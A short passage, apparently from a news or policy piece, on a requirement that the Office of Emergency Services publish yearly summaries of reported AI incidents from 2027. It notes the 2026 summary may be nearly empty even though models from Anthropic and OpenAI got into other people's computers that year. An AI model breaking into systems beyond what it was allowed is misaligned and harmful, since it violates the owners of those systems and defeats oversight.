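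From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported by developers and the public. The summary for 2026 could be close to empty, even though models from both Anthropic and OpenAI got into other people's computers that year.
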